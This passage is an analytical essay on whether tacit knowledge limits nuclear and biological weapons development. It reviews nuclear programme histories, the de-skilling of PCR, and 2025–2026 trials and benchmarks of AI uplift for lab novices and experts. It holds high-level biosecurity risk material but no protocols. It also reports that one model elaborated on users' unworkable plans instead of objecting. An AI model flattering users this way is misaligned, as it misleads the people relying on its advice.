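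The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor management contributed at least as much to the trouble with Fogbank as a lack of trained staff. The group was arguing against politicians who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new weapons and factories, but the audit supports its conclusion. The auditors also largely blamed weak management for problems with another warhead, the W87, which was more than $300 million over budget and about two years late. The agency would have had less to rediscover if it had kept its staff or better records. Once the knowledge was lost, the cost of recovering it depended on how well the agency organised the work. The agency did get its warheads, but it had a rich government's funding and no other country was trying to stop it.

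### Measuring lost experience

The audit gives the cost of relearning, but it cannot show how quickly the knowledge had faded. Economists have measured the rate of forgetting in factories that kept good records. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied the labour Lockheed needed to build each TriStar airliner. The hours per aircraft fell at first, as on any learning curve, but rose again when output slumped in the mid-1970s.

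An ordinary learning curve cannot explain the rise, because the total number of aircraft built never goes down. Benkard therefore allowed experience to fade:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft built last month

Here δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. He estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience in a year, which makes δ about 0.96.

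With that value, a plant that builds at a steady rate stops gaining experience once it has the equivalent of 25 months' output, because each month's new aircraft just replace the 4% that has faded. If it halves its output, its experience eventually halves too, and on the 80% curve each aircraft then takes 25% more labour. Such forgetting may help explain why Boeing's hours rose when it cut bomber production at the end of 1944. A plant that closed for five years would keep about 8% of its experience and need slightly more than twice as much labour per aircraft when it reopened.

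A factory in that position has become inefficient, but it can still build airliners. Benkard measured how much labour the work took, which may matter little to a military programme that gets its weapon in the end. He linked the forgetting partly to layoffs and turnover among Lockheed's workers, so we can't assume his rate applies directly to a small group of designers who stay for decades. Vogel wanted a way to measure how fast the knowledge of former Soviet scientists was eroding. Benkard's method would require a long record of output and of the work that went into each unit, which secret laboratories that make a few experimental devices do not have.

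### Three physicists without a secret

In the 1960s Livermore ran a secret experiment that seemed to point the other way. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory recruited three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The Nth Country Experiment was meant to test whether a few capable people with access only to unclassified information "could produce a credible weapon design". The "Nth country" was whichever country would get the bomb next.

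Three trained physicists with access to a library produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. This is good evidence that a first design does not require a ten-year apprenticeship.

But the experiment ended with a design on paper. Nobody had to produce the material, make the parts or manage a workforce, the tasks that had caused most of the difficulties in the Soviet and British programmes. The three also had help that a real newcomer would lack. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and experienced staff told them what the result would have been. A real team would have had to build the apparatus, get it working and decide whether to trust the result. A design that seems credible on paper can also fail when tested. Livermore's own designers presumably found their plans credible in 1953, but their first two tests failed.

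### Small teams and centrifuges

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp looked at the history of the gas centrifuge in about 20 countries. Centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations or weapons. Kemp argued that small teams had repeatedly developed them without foreign help, and that many developing countries could now do the same. If he is right, export controls protect the world less than governments suppose, and most countries without nuclear weapons lack them because they have not tried to get them.

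MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept much of this. They never said that only an experienced team can teach a new one, and most of the programmes in their table also managed without such a teacher. But Kemp's cases challenge the assumption that relearning must be slow. Engineers can repeatedly run a single centrifuge, see how it performs and change it, so they get the quick feedback that makes practice effective. Nobody could do that with complete nuclear weapons, which were expensive to test and politically hard to hide.

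His argument is also limited to the material, which a state still has to turn into a weapon. Keeping a large plant going is harder than running a few machines in a workshop, and it takes managers and maintenance crews as well as clever engineers. Still, analysts have generally treated the supply of material as the main barrier to nuclear weapons. If small teams can overcome the technical part of that barrier on their own, the practical skill needed for the later work matters more as a source of delay, and so does any policy that affects whether governments want the weapons.

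### Slower, but rarely stopped

Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme, makes it more expensive and causes early failures, which fits both sets of evidence. He calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A government with resources, a civilian nuclear programme and patience will be hard to stop, and he gives North Korea as an example. The Soviet Union and China had no experienced weapons designer to teach them, but they still built nuclear weapons by spending years on work that others had already done.

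This evidence is biased, because a list of countries that tested a bomb leaves out those that gave up, some of which may have done so partly because the work was going badly. But the best-known failures have other explanations as well. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and a war and international inspectors ended the Iraqi programme ten years later. Libya abandoned its programme under diplomatic pressure. It is hard to find a state that wanted the bomb badly, had the money and the material, and was left alone, yet failed for lack of skill.

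The evidence also doesn't establish a standard delay. Judging by Pakistan, a state working from someone else's design could plausibly need several years, but a programme with experienced engineers and quick feedback could need much less. Outsiders may not know which kind of programme they are looking at. Dennis thinks Western intelligence agencies misread Iraq before 1991 because they did not understand how skilled its people were. They expected the Iraqis to start from the point other countries had reached, not to go back to methods from the Manhattan Project.

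## How skill gets built into instructions, kits and machines

A government building its first nuclear weapon may have to repeat work that others did in the 1940s. A biologist copying a piece of DNA, however, no longer has to go through what the method's first users did, because manufacturers have built much of those users' skill into a machine and its supplies. How much people's lack of skill limits the danger from a technique therefore depends partly on the technique's age.

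### The technician with golden hands

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to study. In *A Sociology of Knowledge Machine*, Lynch compares it to a photocopier and then, more exactly, to a word processor's search function, because it finds one passage in a very long text and copies only that passage. Hospitals use PCR to detect infections, and police laboratories use it to compare blood from a crime scene with a suspect's.

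Each round of heating and cooling in the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) ideally doubles the number of DNA copies, so 30 rounds turn one copy into 2³⁰, or about a billion. If only 90% of the copies double in each round, the total is 1.9³⁰, or about 230 million, and at 80% it is about 45 million. Small faults in the preparation therefore have large effects. The reaction may also copy stray DNA from another person.

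In the early days of PCR, according to Dennis, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later standardised the technique and turned it into a "black box", a device that people can use without understanding what happens inside. Laboratory staff now need training on their own machine, but they do not need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing PCR.

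Part of the change came from a better ingredient. Heat destroys most DNA-copying enzymes, so a technician using one has to add more in every round. The biotechnology company Cetus patented an enzyme that survives the heating, taken from a microbe that lives in Yellowstone's hot springs. A machine could then run all the rounds unattended. The new enzyme made that part of the technician's work unnecessary, so nobody had to put it into words. In 1991 Cetus sold its PCR patent for $300 million.

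PCR worked better as a black box in some settings than in others. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) studied its use in science, medicine, industry and police work, interviewing technicians and managers as well as scientists. In many settings they found a stable product with standard uses, but in others it was still "a highly flexible and often problematic procedure". It is presumably most stable where staff run the same test on the same kind of sample every day.

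People also had to agree on what a PCR result proved. In 1991 a New Jersey court held a hearing on whether a jury could see PCR evidence about blood found in a murder suspect's car. The FBI had tested the commercial system extensively, but the prosecution still had to show that scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. Lawyers in such hearings could dispute which field was relevant and whether its members agreed. Such agreement is a matter of collective tacit knowledge, which people do not acquire by buying a machine.

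Amateurs in Manchester later built their own PCR machine and tested it against an open-source kit and a university's commercial model. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, report that the group had most trouble with a pipette, a precise dropper for moving tiny amounts of liquid. The machine automated work that once needed exceptional manual skill, but someone still had to handle the samples. The more experienced members said that learning to do this properly had taken them weeks, which is a real obstacle but a much smaller one than an apprenticeship of several years.

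### Manuals, films, kits, services and robots

A better manual mainly replaces relational tacit knowledge, the unwritten details. Finding out what to add is difficult. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel quotes the science scholar David Gooding, who observed that once people master a procedure, the skills behind it "drop out of the account". Outsiders often have to ask about these skills, as the researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses did. Authors also tend to write for readers who can already find faults and adapt a method.

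Using a manual requires a new skill, adapting its method to local conditions. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that laboratories differ in their water, equipment, supplies and staff, so a protocol written in one may not work unchanged in another. Staff at Stepnogorsk had detailed protocols and help from the original team, but they still took five years to reproduce the Soviet anthrax weapon and spent three of those years adapting the process to the site.

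Filmed demonstrations convey more than written instructions, because some things, such as how quickly a hand should move, are easier to show than to describe. The Journal of Visualized Experiments has published films of laboratory techniques since 2006. The films pass on relational knowledge and give a learner something to imitate, but they do not replace somatic tacit knowledge, because she still has to practise. She also has to judge her own attempts, without a teacher to point out what she is doing differently from the person on screen.

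In *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, Tucker takes such films as a sign that tacit knowledge has become more important in biology. They could equally be a sign that this knowledge has become easier to pass on without a visit, and both may be true if techniques become harder while teaching improves. Papers for meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention have supported both views. One predicted that websites and kits would help less skilled people do work that once took significant training, according to Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. A later paper described a growing need for tacit knowledge, because scientists who want to reproduce a result are now encouraged to work alongside the laboratory that first got it.

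The manufacturer of a kit prepares and tests the ingredients, so the user does not need the trained eye or steady hand that preparing them would take. But she may not know what is in the kit, and when it fails she has to work out whether the problem is the kit, the sample or her own handling. Tucker wrote in 2011 that a few standard methods of genetic engineering, all more than 20 years old, had become simple enough for undergraduates and even advanced high school students.

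Marris and colleagues object that kits cannot supply the skills people gain by trial and error or from a master. They cite Collins's view that even a bread machine with an instruction manual takes some tacit knowledge to use. He is surely right, but its owner needs much less of that knowledge than a baker does, and how much of a barrier remains depends on how much tacit knowledge users still need.

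Paid services let customers use other people's skill without anyone having to make it explicit or build it into a tool. A customer can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. For that one step, the company's staff can supply all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The customer still has to know what to order, check what arrives and fit it into the rest of her work, which may be the harder part. The company can also refuse her order. DNA companies began adopting rules for screening orders and customers in 2008 and 2009, so a buyer may have to explain herself, unlike the owner of a manual.

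Automation mostly replaces somatic knowledge. In the essay *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI explains that engineers can tune a laboratory robot to reproduce small judgements that experienced scientists make without thinking, such as how long to pause after releasing a liquid. Pharmaceutical companies already use such systems. But experts have to recalibrate the equipment for each new sequence of tasks, and somebody has to notice when it drifts. If calibration takes 200 hours and saves one hour per run, it takes 200 runs to recover the time spent. Automation therefore helps most with work that people repeat often, and much less with something a small group wants to do once.

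The Wilson Center policy brief *The Intelligent Connected Biolabs of the Future* predicts that laboratory machines will require less and less tacit knowledge, which would open genetic engineering to people with little or no formal training in biology. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose robots guided by AI could eventually make laboratory expertise much easier to transfer.

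### Is biology becoming easy?

Synthetic biologists try to make living things easier to engineer, and some hope to do it by assembling standard DNA parts, much as electronics engineers assemble components. In 2009 the political scientist Gautam Mukunda and two colleagues called this "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" in bioengineering, and warned that such knowledge was one of the main barriers to biological weapons. They feared de-skilling, a fall in the skill that a technique demands. Christopher Chyba of Princeton similarly expected that automation and commercial products would open advanced methods to people with only basic training, including terrorists.

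Vogel replies that advances which look easy in print have depended on unusual laboratories. In 2002, virologists at Stony Brook built a virus from its published genetic sequence, using materials that anyone in the field could buy. Vogel found that the experiment worked only after they had developed a feel for when one ingredient was ready. Others who had the written method and free access to the materials could not repeat the experiment, and even specialists in that virus found the skill hard to acquire. In 2008, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had assembled the genome of a bacterium, which had taken ten researchers several years, with help from three companies.

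These cases are good evidence that a published article does not let just anyone repeat an experiment. They are weaker evidence about how difficult the techniques will remain, because both laboratories were doing something for the first time. A sociologist studying PCR in its first years would also have found a technique that depended on a few gifted people. Tucker's evidence is compatible with Vogel's, because his examples of de-skilled techniques are decades old, while her examples of difficult ones were new when she studied them.

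The disagreement is then about how fast techniques become easier, and whether all of them do. Vogel describes research by the sociologist Paul Martin and others which found that new biotechnologies typically took about 35 years to mature and become useful. But PCR spread into medicine, industry and the courts within about a decade of its invention. Other techniques never became easy. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who studied attempts between 1925 and 1955 to breed plants by causing mutations with X-rays, radium and chemicals. Promoters promised that amateur gardeners would soon be doing it. Breeders did produce new roses and orchids, but the method never became easy enough for amateurs. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar prediction about genetic engineering, imagining children competing to grow the prickliest cactus.

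Unlike many techniques, PCR also had a large market. Hospitals, researchers and police forces all wanted it, so a company could make a great deal of money by making it easy. Firms have the same reason to simplify any dual-use method with a large peaceful market, but not a task that only a weapons programme would want. Olvera notes that no legitimate automated laboratory would take on the most dangerous parts of the work. The ordinary steps are therefore likely to become easy first.

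Jefferson and colleagues dispute the claim that synthetic biology has made biology easy for anyone, or soon will. They call the claim a myth, though they don't mean that it is simply false. Scientists at a workshop they organised compared the field to aircraft manufacture. Engineers build aeroplanes systematically from well-understood parts, but a member of the public still can't build and fly one. Standard parts reduce the need for some craft skills, but the work still takes specialists, teams and large facilities, and may require new skills.

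The international student competition iGEM, in which teams engineer living cells using standard parts, provides some evidence that such parts do not remove the need for laboratory skill. Many parts did not work reliably, and a result from one laboratory often could not be reproduced in another. One student planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then use them. Biology students ended up doing most of the practical work, usually with considerable help from senior staff.

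This shows that enthusiasm and a catalogue of parts were not enough, at least around 2010. But an iGEM project has a fixed deadline, and the student who gave up said time was the problem. Someone with two years might have learned the basics. The observations are also more than a decade old, which matters when the question is how quickly a field is changing.

Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, take a middle position. They find that information technology has contributed to the "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge, but they also warn that people who ignore what remains get a distorted picture of the threat. A simple calculation shows how a large improvement in one part of the work can leave most of the difficulty in place. If a new tool makes a share p of a learner's work s times faster, the whole job takes

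(1 − p) + p/s

of the time it took before. If 30% of the work becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 73% of the original time, and even a tool that made that share instantaneous would leave 70%. Tucker thought in 2011 that de-skilling had affected only a few steps in building a whole genome, and that the hardest ones came after the DNA had arrived in the post. The erosion becomes much more serious once it reaches those steps, so an assessment has to say which steps have become easier.

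### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) want analysts to stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. They begin with a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry for a bomb. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, he had no real scientific training and learned mainly from the internet, repeatedly working out for himself why something had gone wrong. From this and other cases, Brent and McKelvey list what makes a technical project succeed. They claim that language models can put much of the guidance into words, and support this with dialogues they held with three models from 2024.

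The Norwegian case shows that a person can do hard technical work without a mentor, but it gives little evidence of how often people who try this fail. If each person who tries something of this kind alone has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one person in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One known success is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 99%, and people who give up rarely leave a record.

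The rarity of biological attacks does not settle the matter either, because it reflects motive as well as skill, and the two are hard to separate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill evidently have no wish to misuse it. The deadliest recent American case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and investigators attributed the letters to a professional biologist who worked for the Department of Defense.

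Brent and McKelvey also reason from chemistry to biology, since they consider the Norwegian's task more complex than the biological work that worries them. But a complex task may need less tacit knowledge than a simple one if the instructions are clear and mistakes show quickly. Interviews with members of Aum Shinrikyo led researchers to suggest that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones. One reason, according to Olvera, is that a trace impurity in a chemical usually stays a trace, whereas a stray microbe multiplies.

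This is a difference of degree, since Polanyi held that all scientific research depends on tacit knowledge. Some people also think writers exaggerate how much skill biology takes. One reader of Olvera's essay, who claimed to have worked with DNA, replied that most of it requires only basic coordination and familiarity with a pipette. The comment is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but it is consistent with the experience of the Manchester amateurs, who learned in weeks. The Norwegian case is less informative about biology because the man's difficulties did not resemble a biologist's.

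Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can supply guidance in words is better supported. Fault-finding skill, for instance, is partly relational. An experienced colleague can often say what probably went wrong, as the Russian physicist did with the sapphire measurements in Glasgow, and a model that has learned from many such explanations may be able to do the same. Models have also improved since 2024. To that extent, an AI system can replace the colleague an isolated learner lacks.

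Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell whether the guidance is right, and that even perfect instructions are still explicit knowledge and do not give anyone the skill to carry them out. Her first point is strongest when mistakes stay hidden for a long time. When a bad result shows at once, a novice who could not have spotted the error beforehand can still learn that the advice was wrong and ask again. Her second point is harder to answer, because Brent and McKelvey's dialogues can show that a model gives accurate advice but not that a person who received it would finish the work. Finding that out takes trials in which novices use the advice at a laboratory bench and researchers record how far they get.

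## What trials with language models show about laboratory skill

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves molecular biology. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best language models of the time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in how many people in each group finished the main sequence of tasks. Most experts who forecast the result had expected the models to help a good deal.

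### Eight weeks at the bench

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial and randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked independently for 39 four-hour sessions. The first of the five tasks was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a low-risk virus. Together, these stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The fifth task was to measure genetic material.

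The researchers told participants what to produce but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included unnecessary items. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could not email anyone or post questions on a forum, so they could not get the kind of help that the builders of the TEA laser got by telephone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the companies' safety filters were off. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

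Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
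| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a lead this large about 6% of the time. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the lead was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This result deserves less weight because excluding dropouts partly undoes the random assignment, and because one of several tasks may well show a large gap by luck.

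Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success and one more than twice as high, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at 85%. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers divided the work into. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who get past an early step are more likely to be ahead at the later ones.

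### Too few finishers

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would finish the core tasks without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 trial participants with models would have finished, but only four did. The trial is strong evidence against a benefit as large as the forecasters expected.

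The trial by Hong and colleagues provides much weaker evidence about smaller benefits than about large ones. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. If each of 77 people has a 6% chance of finishing, the expected number of finishers is between four and five, and the actual number will often be as low as three or as high as seven. Two groups with the same chance can easily differ by three people. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

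The forecasters included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without models and 40% with them, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. The comparison is uncertain with so few virologists, but like the Russian weapons scientist who thought terrorists could easily repeat his work, the virologists may have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

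The success rates also suggest that novices differ widely in ability. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the rates in the table would give the expected share of participants completing all of them, about 2% with models and 1% without. The actual figures were well above that, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus. This does not fully explain the gap, so the same few people probably tended to do well throughout. An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable can do.

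### What held the novices back

Several details of the trial do not fit the interpretation that the models supplied the explicit knowledge and people still failed because they lacked tacit knowledge.

More than half of the people without models succeeded at cell culture with nobody to teach them, although it was supposed to be the task that needed a mentor. A beginner has to learn to keep the cells free of contamination and to judge by eye whether they are healthy, which is somatic tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. Both groups did better than the researchers had expected. A likely reason is that a novice who makes a mistake can soon see that the cells are dying and start again. Kahneman and Klein thought people need this kind of feedback to develop reliable intuition.

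Videos probably helped too, since both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better from a demonstration than from text. Everyone had YouTube, so the trial cannot show how novices would have managed without it, but it suggests that video can convey much of what a mentor teaches for this task.

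Cloning went badly for a different reason. Participants had to identify the right pieces of DNA and supplies, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong products. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. The missing knowledge was explicit, meaning that someone who had it could have written it down.

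Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) support this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models often gave wrong advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result may not reflect what novices could do now. A repeat with newer models should show a clear gain in cloning if bad advice was the main obstacle there, but not if clumsy handling was.

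The wrong advice is also relevant to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices cannot tell good guidance from bad. Participants could have their assembled DNA read within a day, so they quickly found out that something was wrong, but not which piece of advice had caused it. An experienced biologist might have spotted the wrong sequence before starting.

Some participants may also have used the models badly, although everyone had four hours of training beforehand. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think they were less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

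A trial would need other comparison groups to separate these explanations. One group could work from a complete and correct written method, and another could telephone an experienced biologist. If people with a perfect method still failed, the remaining barrier would be practice or judgement. If the telephone group succeeded, a colleague could put into words much of what the others lacked. Hong and colleagues had neither group, so their trial measures how much the models of mid-2025 helped, but not how much any adviser could help.

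Nine people completed all the core tasks without a teacher, five of them without any AI, in about 156 hours each. The barrier for these tasks was therefore high but not absolute. However, conditions were favourable, because the researchers had equipped the laboratory and bought the supplies, made some tasks simpler than real work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project.

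### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues had already run a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a three-day task of getting bacteria to make a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT.

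Three people with ChatGPT and one without finished all three days on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other. These numbers are much too small to show that the AI helped. Seven of the ten people finished, and dividing the ten at random would put at least four of those seven in the ChatGPT group half the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

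The researchers learned more from watching people work. In preparatory sessions, they had tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none, and volunteers found the conversation distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The version used in the trial itself did not have this problem, but participants complained that sorting through its long answers slowed them down.

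Like a written method, this model could not describe the particular machine on the user's bench, whereas an experienced colleague in the room would have pointed to the right control. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore think future trials should record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the AI, and worry less about whether the overall difference is statistically significant. That advice makes sense for a trial of ten people, but a policymaker who wants to know how much more likely a novice is to succeed with AI still needs a larger trial.

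### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

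The two studies used models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain the difference between a factor of about four and a factor of about 1.4. But the two factors are not strictly comparable. When 55% of people succeed without help, as in cell culture, even a perfect assistant could raise the success rate only 1.8-fold. A fourfold gain is possible only where the unaided score is low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work.

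The participants also differed. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through many written questions over two months, alternately with and without language models. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience mostly did one long computer task each. Some in both groups had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using them than the Boston students.

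Even so, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were assisting. On a written problem the model can do the whole task, and a novice who submits its answer unchanged gets the credit without having learned anything. In the laboratory she has to carry out the model's instructions herself. Much of the fourfold gain on a computer therefore comes from the model doing the novice's work, and it is weak evidence of how well she could follow a model's instructions with her hands.

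Earlier studies of planning on paper had found much smaller effects. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people in which GPT-4 helped at most slightly more than the internet did, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between plans made with and without language models. Both used older models, and the contrast with Zhang's results is consistent with models having improved rapidly at written work between 2024 and 2025.

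### Experts writing plans

Trials with trained biologists have so far involved only written work. Anthropic reported two such trials in April 2026, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks.

In the first trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. They had 16 hours. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans by the 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model's users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But the best plan contained two critical failures, so no plan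 would have worked as written.

Critical failures did not fall steadily from one model to the next. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. However, they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and groups of ten or twelve people can differ by chance. The system also wrote five plans on its own, which averaged 4.0 critical failures. As in Zhang's study, the model did about as well alone as with a person's help, although the people in this trial had doctorates.

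In the second trial, ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable proposals instead of objecting to them.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. Several concluded that it helped most in the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that it might only have seemed so, because people find it harder to recognise mistakes outside their own field. If he is right, novices will tend to overrate the model's advice, at least until they try it. Participants in Active Site's trial had to try the advice they got, and their opinion of the models fell.

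Anthropic notes a significant gap between writing a perfect protocol and executing it. But in a later system card, from June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Such groups may already include people with the practical skills that novices lack, so a better plan could help them more than it would help novices.

### Questions about bench work

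Trials take months, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions they can use to score a new model in hours. Some benchmarks are meant to test practical know-how. The best known of these is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and often include a picture. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the model must identify all the true ones and no false ones to be marked correct.

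Virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Chan and colleagues, while the leading model at the test's launch scored 43.8%. *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that the company's models went from below the experts' score to well above it within a year.

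The all-or-nothing marking lowers these scores and widens the differences between them. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Someone who judges each statement correctly 89% of the time scores 44%. A doubled score can therefore come from making about half as many mistakes, which is a real advantage but doesn't mean knowing twice as much.

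It is doubtful that such a test measures tacit knowledge at all. Someone has to put the problem into words to write a question, and the answer into words to mark it. Know-how that can be written down in this way is explicit by the time it reaches the model, and was at most relational tacit knowledge before then. A written question cannot test for a steady hand, and a picture tests a trained eye only after someone else has decided which moment to photograph.

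A high score is still informative, because a model that can answer questions virologists would normally have to ask a colleague can supply some of what the TEA laser builders learned on their visits. But the person who wrote the question has already done part of the expert's work by noticing that something was wrong, choosing the details that mattered, and describing them in the right terms. A novice who says only that her cells look strange gives the model much less information. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason benchmark scores may not predict how much a model helps beginners.

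Scores fall when the questions become more like real work. *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of an earlier set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, replaced multiple choice with open answers and often made models find the relevant document themselves. The models tested were 26 to 46 percentage points less accurate than on the original. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a question set that the software company Benchling built to test know-how, using the changes that scientists made when they used published methods. Those changes can reveal what the methods left out, but the set can include only changes that somebody recorded.

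*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test despite the name, uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. An AI agent receives the evidence the scientists had at the time and has to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, rather like Ryle's cook, who knows the right rule but does not think of it when she needs it.

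The test covers only 20 decisions and comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works with laboratories on such problems. It also treats the laboratory's decisions as the right answers, although another good scientist might have chosen differently. Still, it comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring the judgement that people acquire by working in a field. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks with a similar aim. The tasks use raw results, which are often ambiguous, because the images in scientific papers, unlike everyday results, have been selected.

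### The trials still missing

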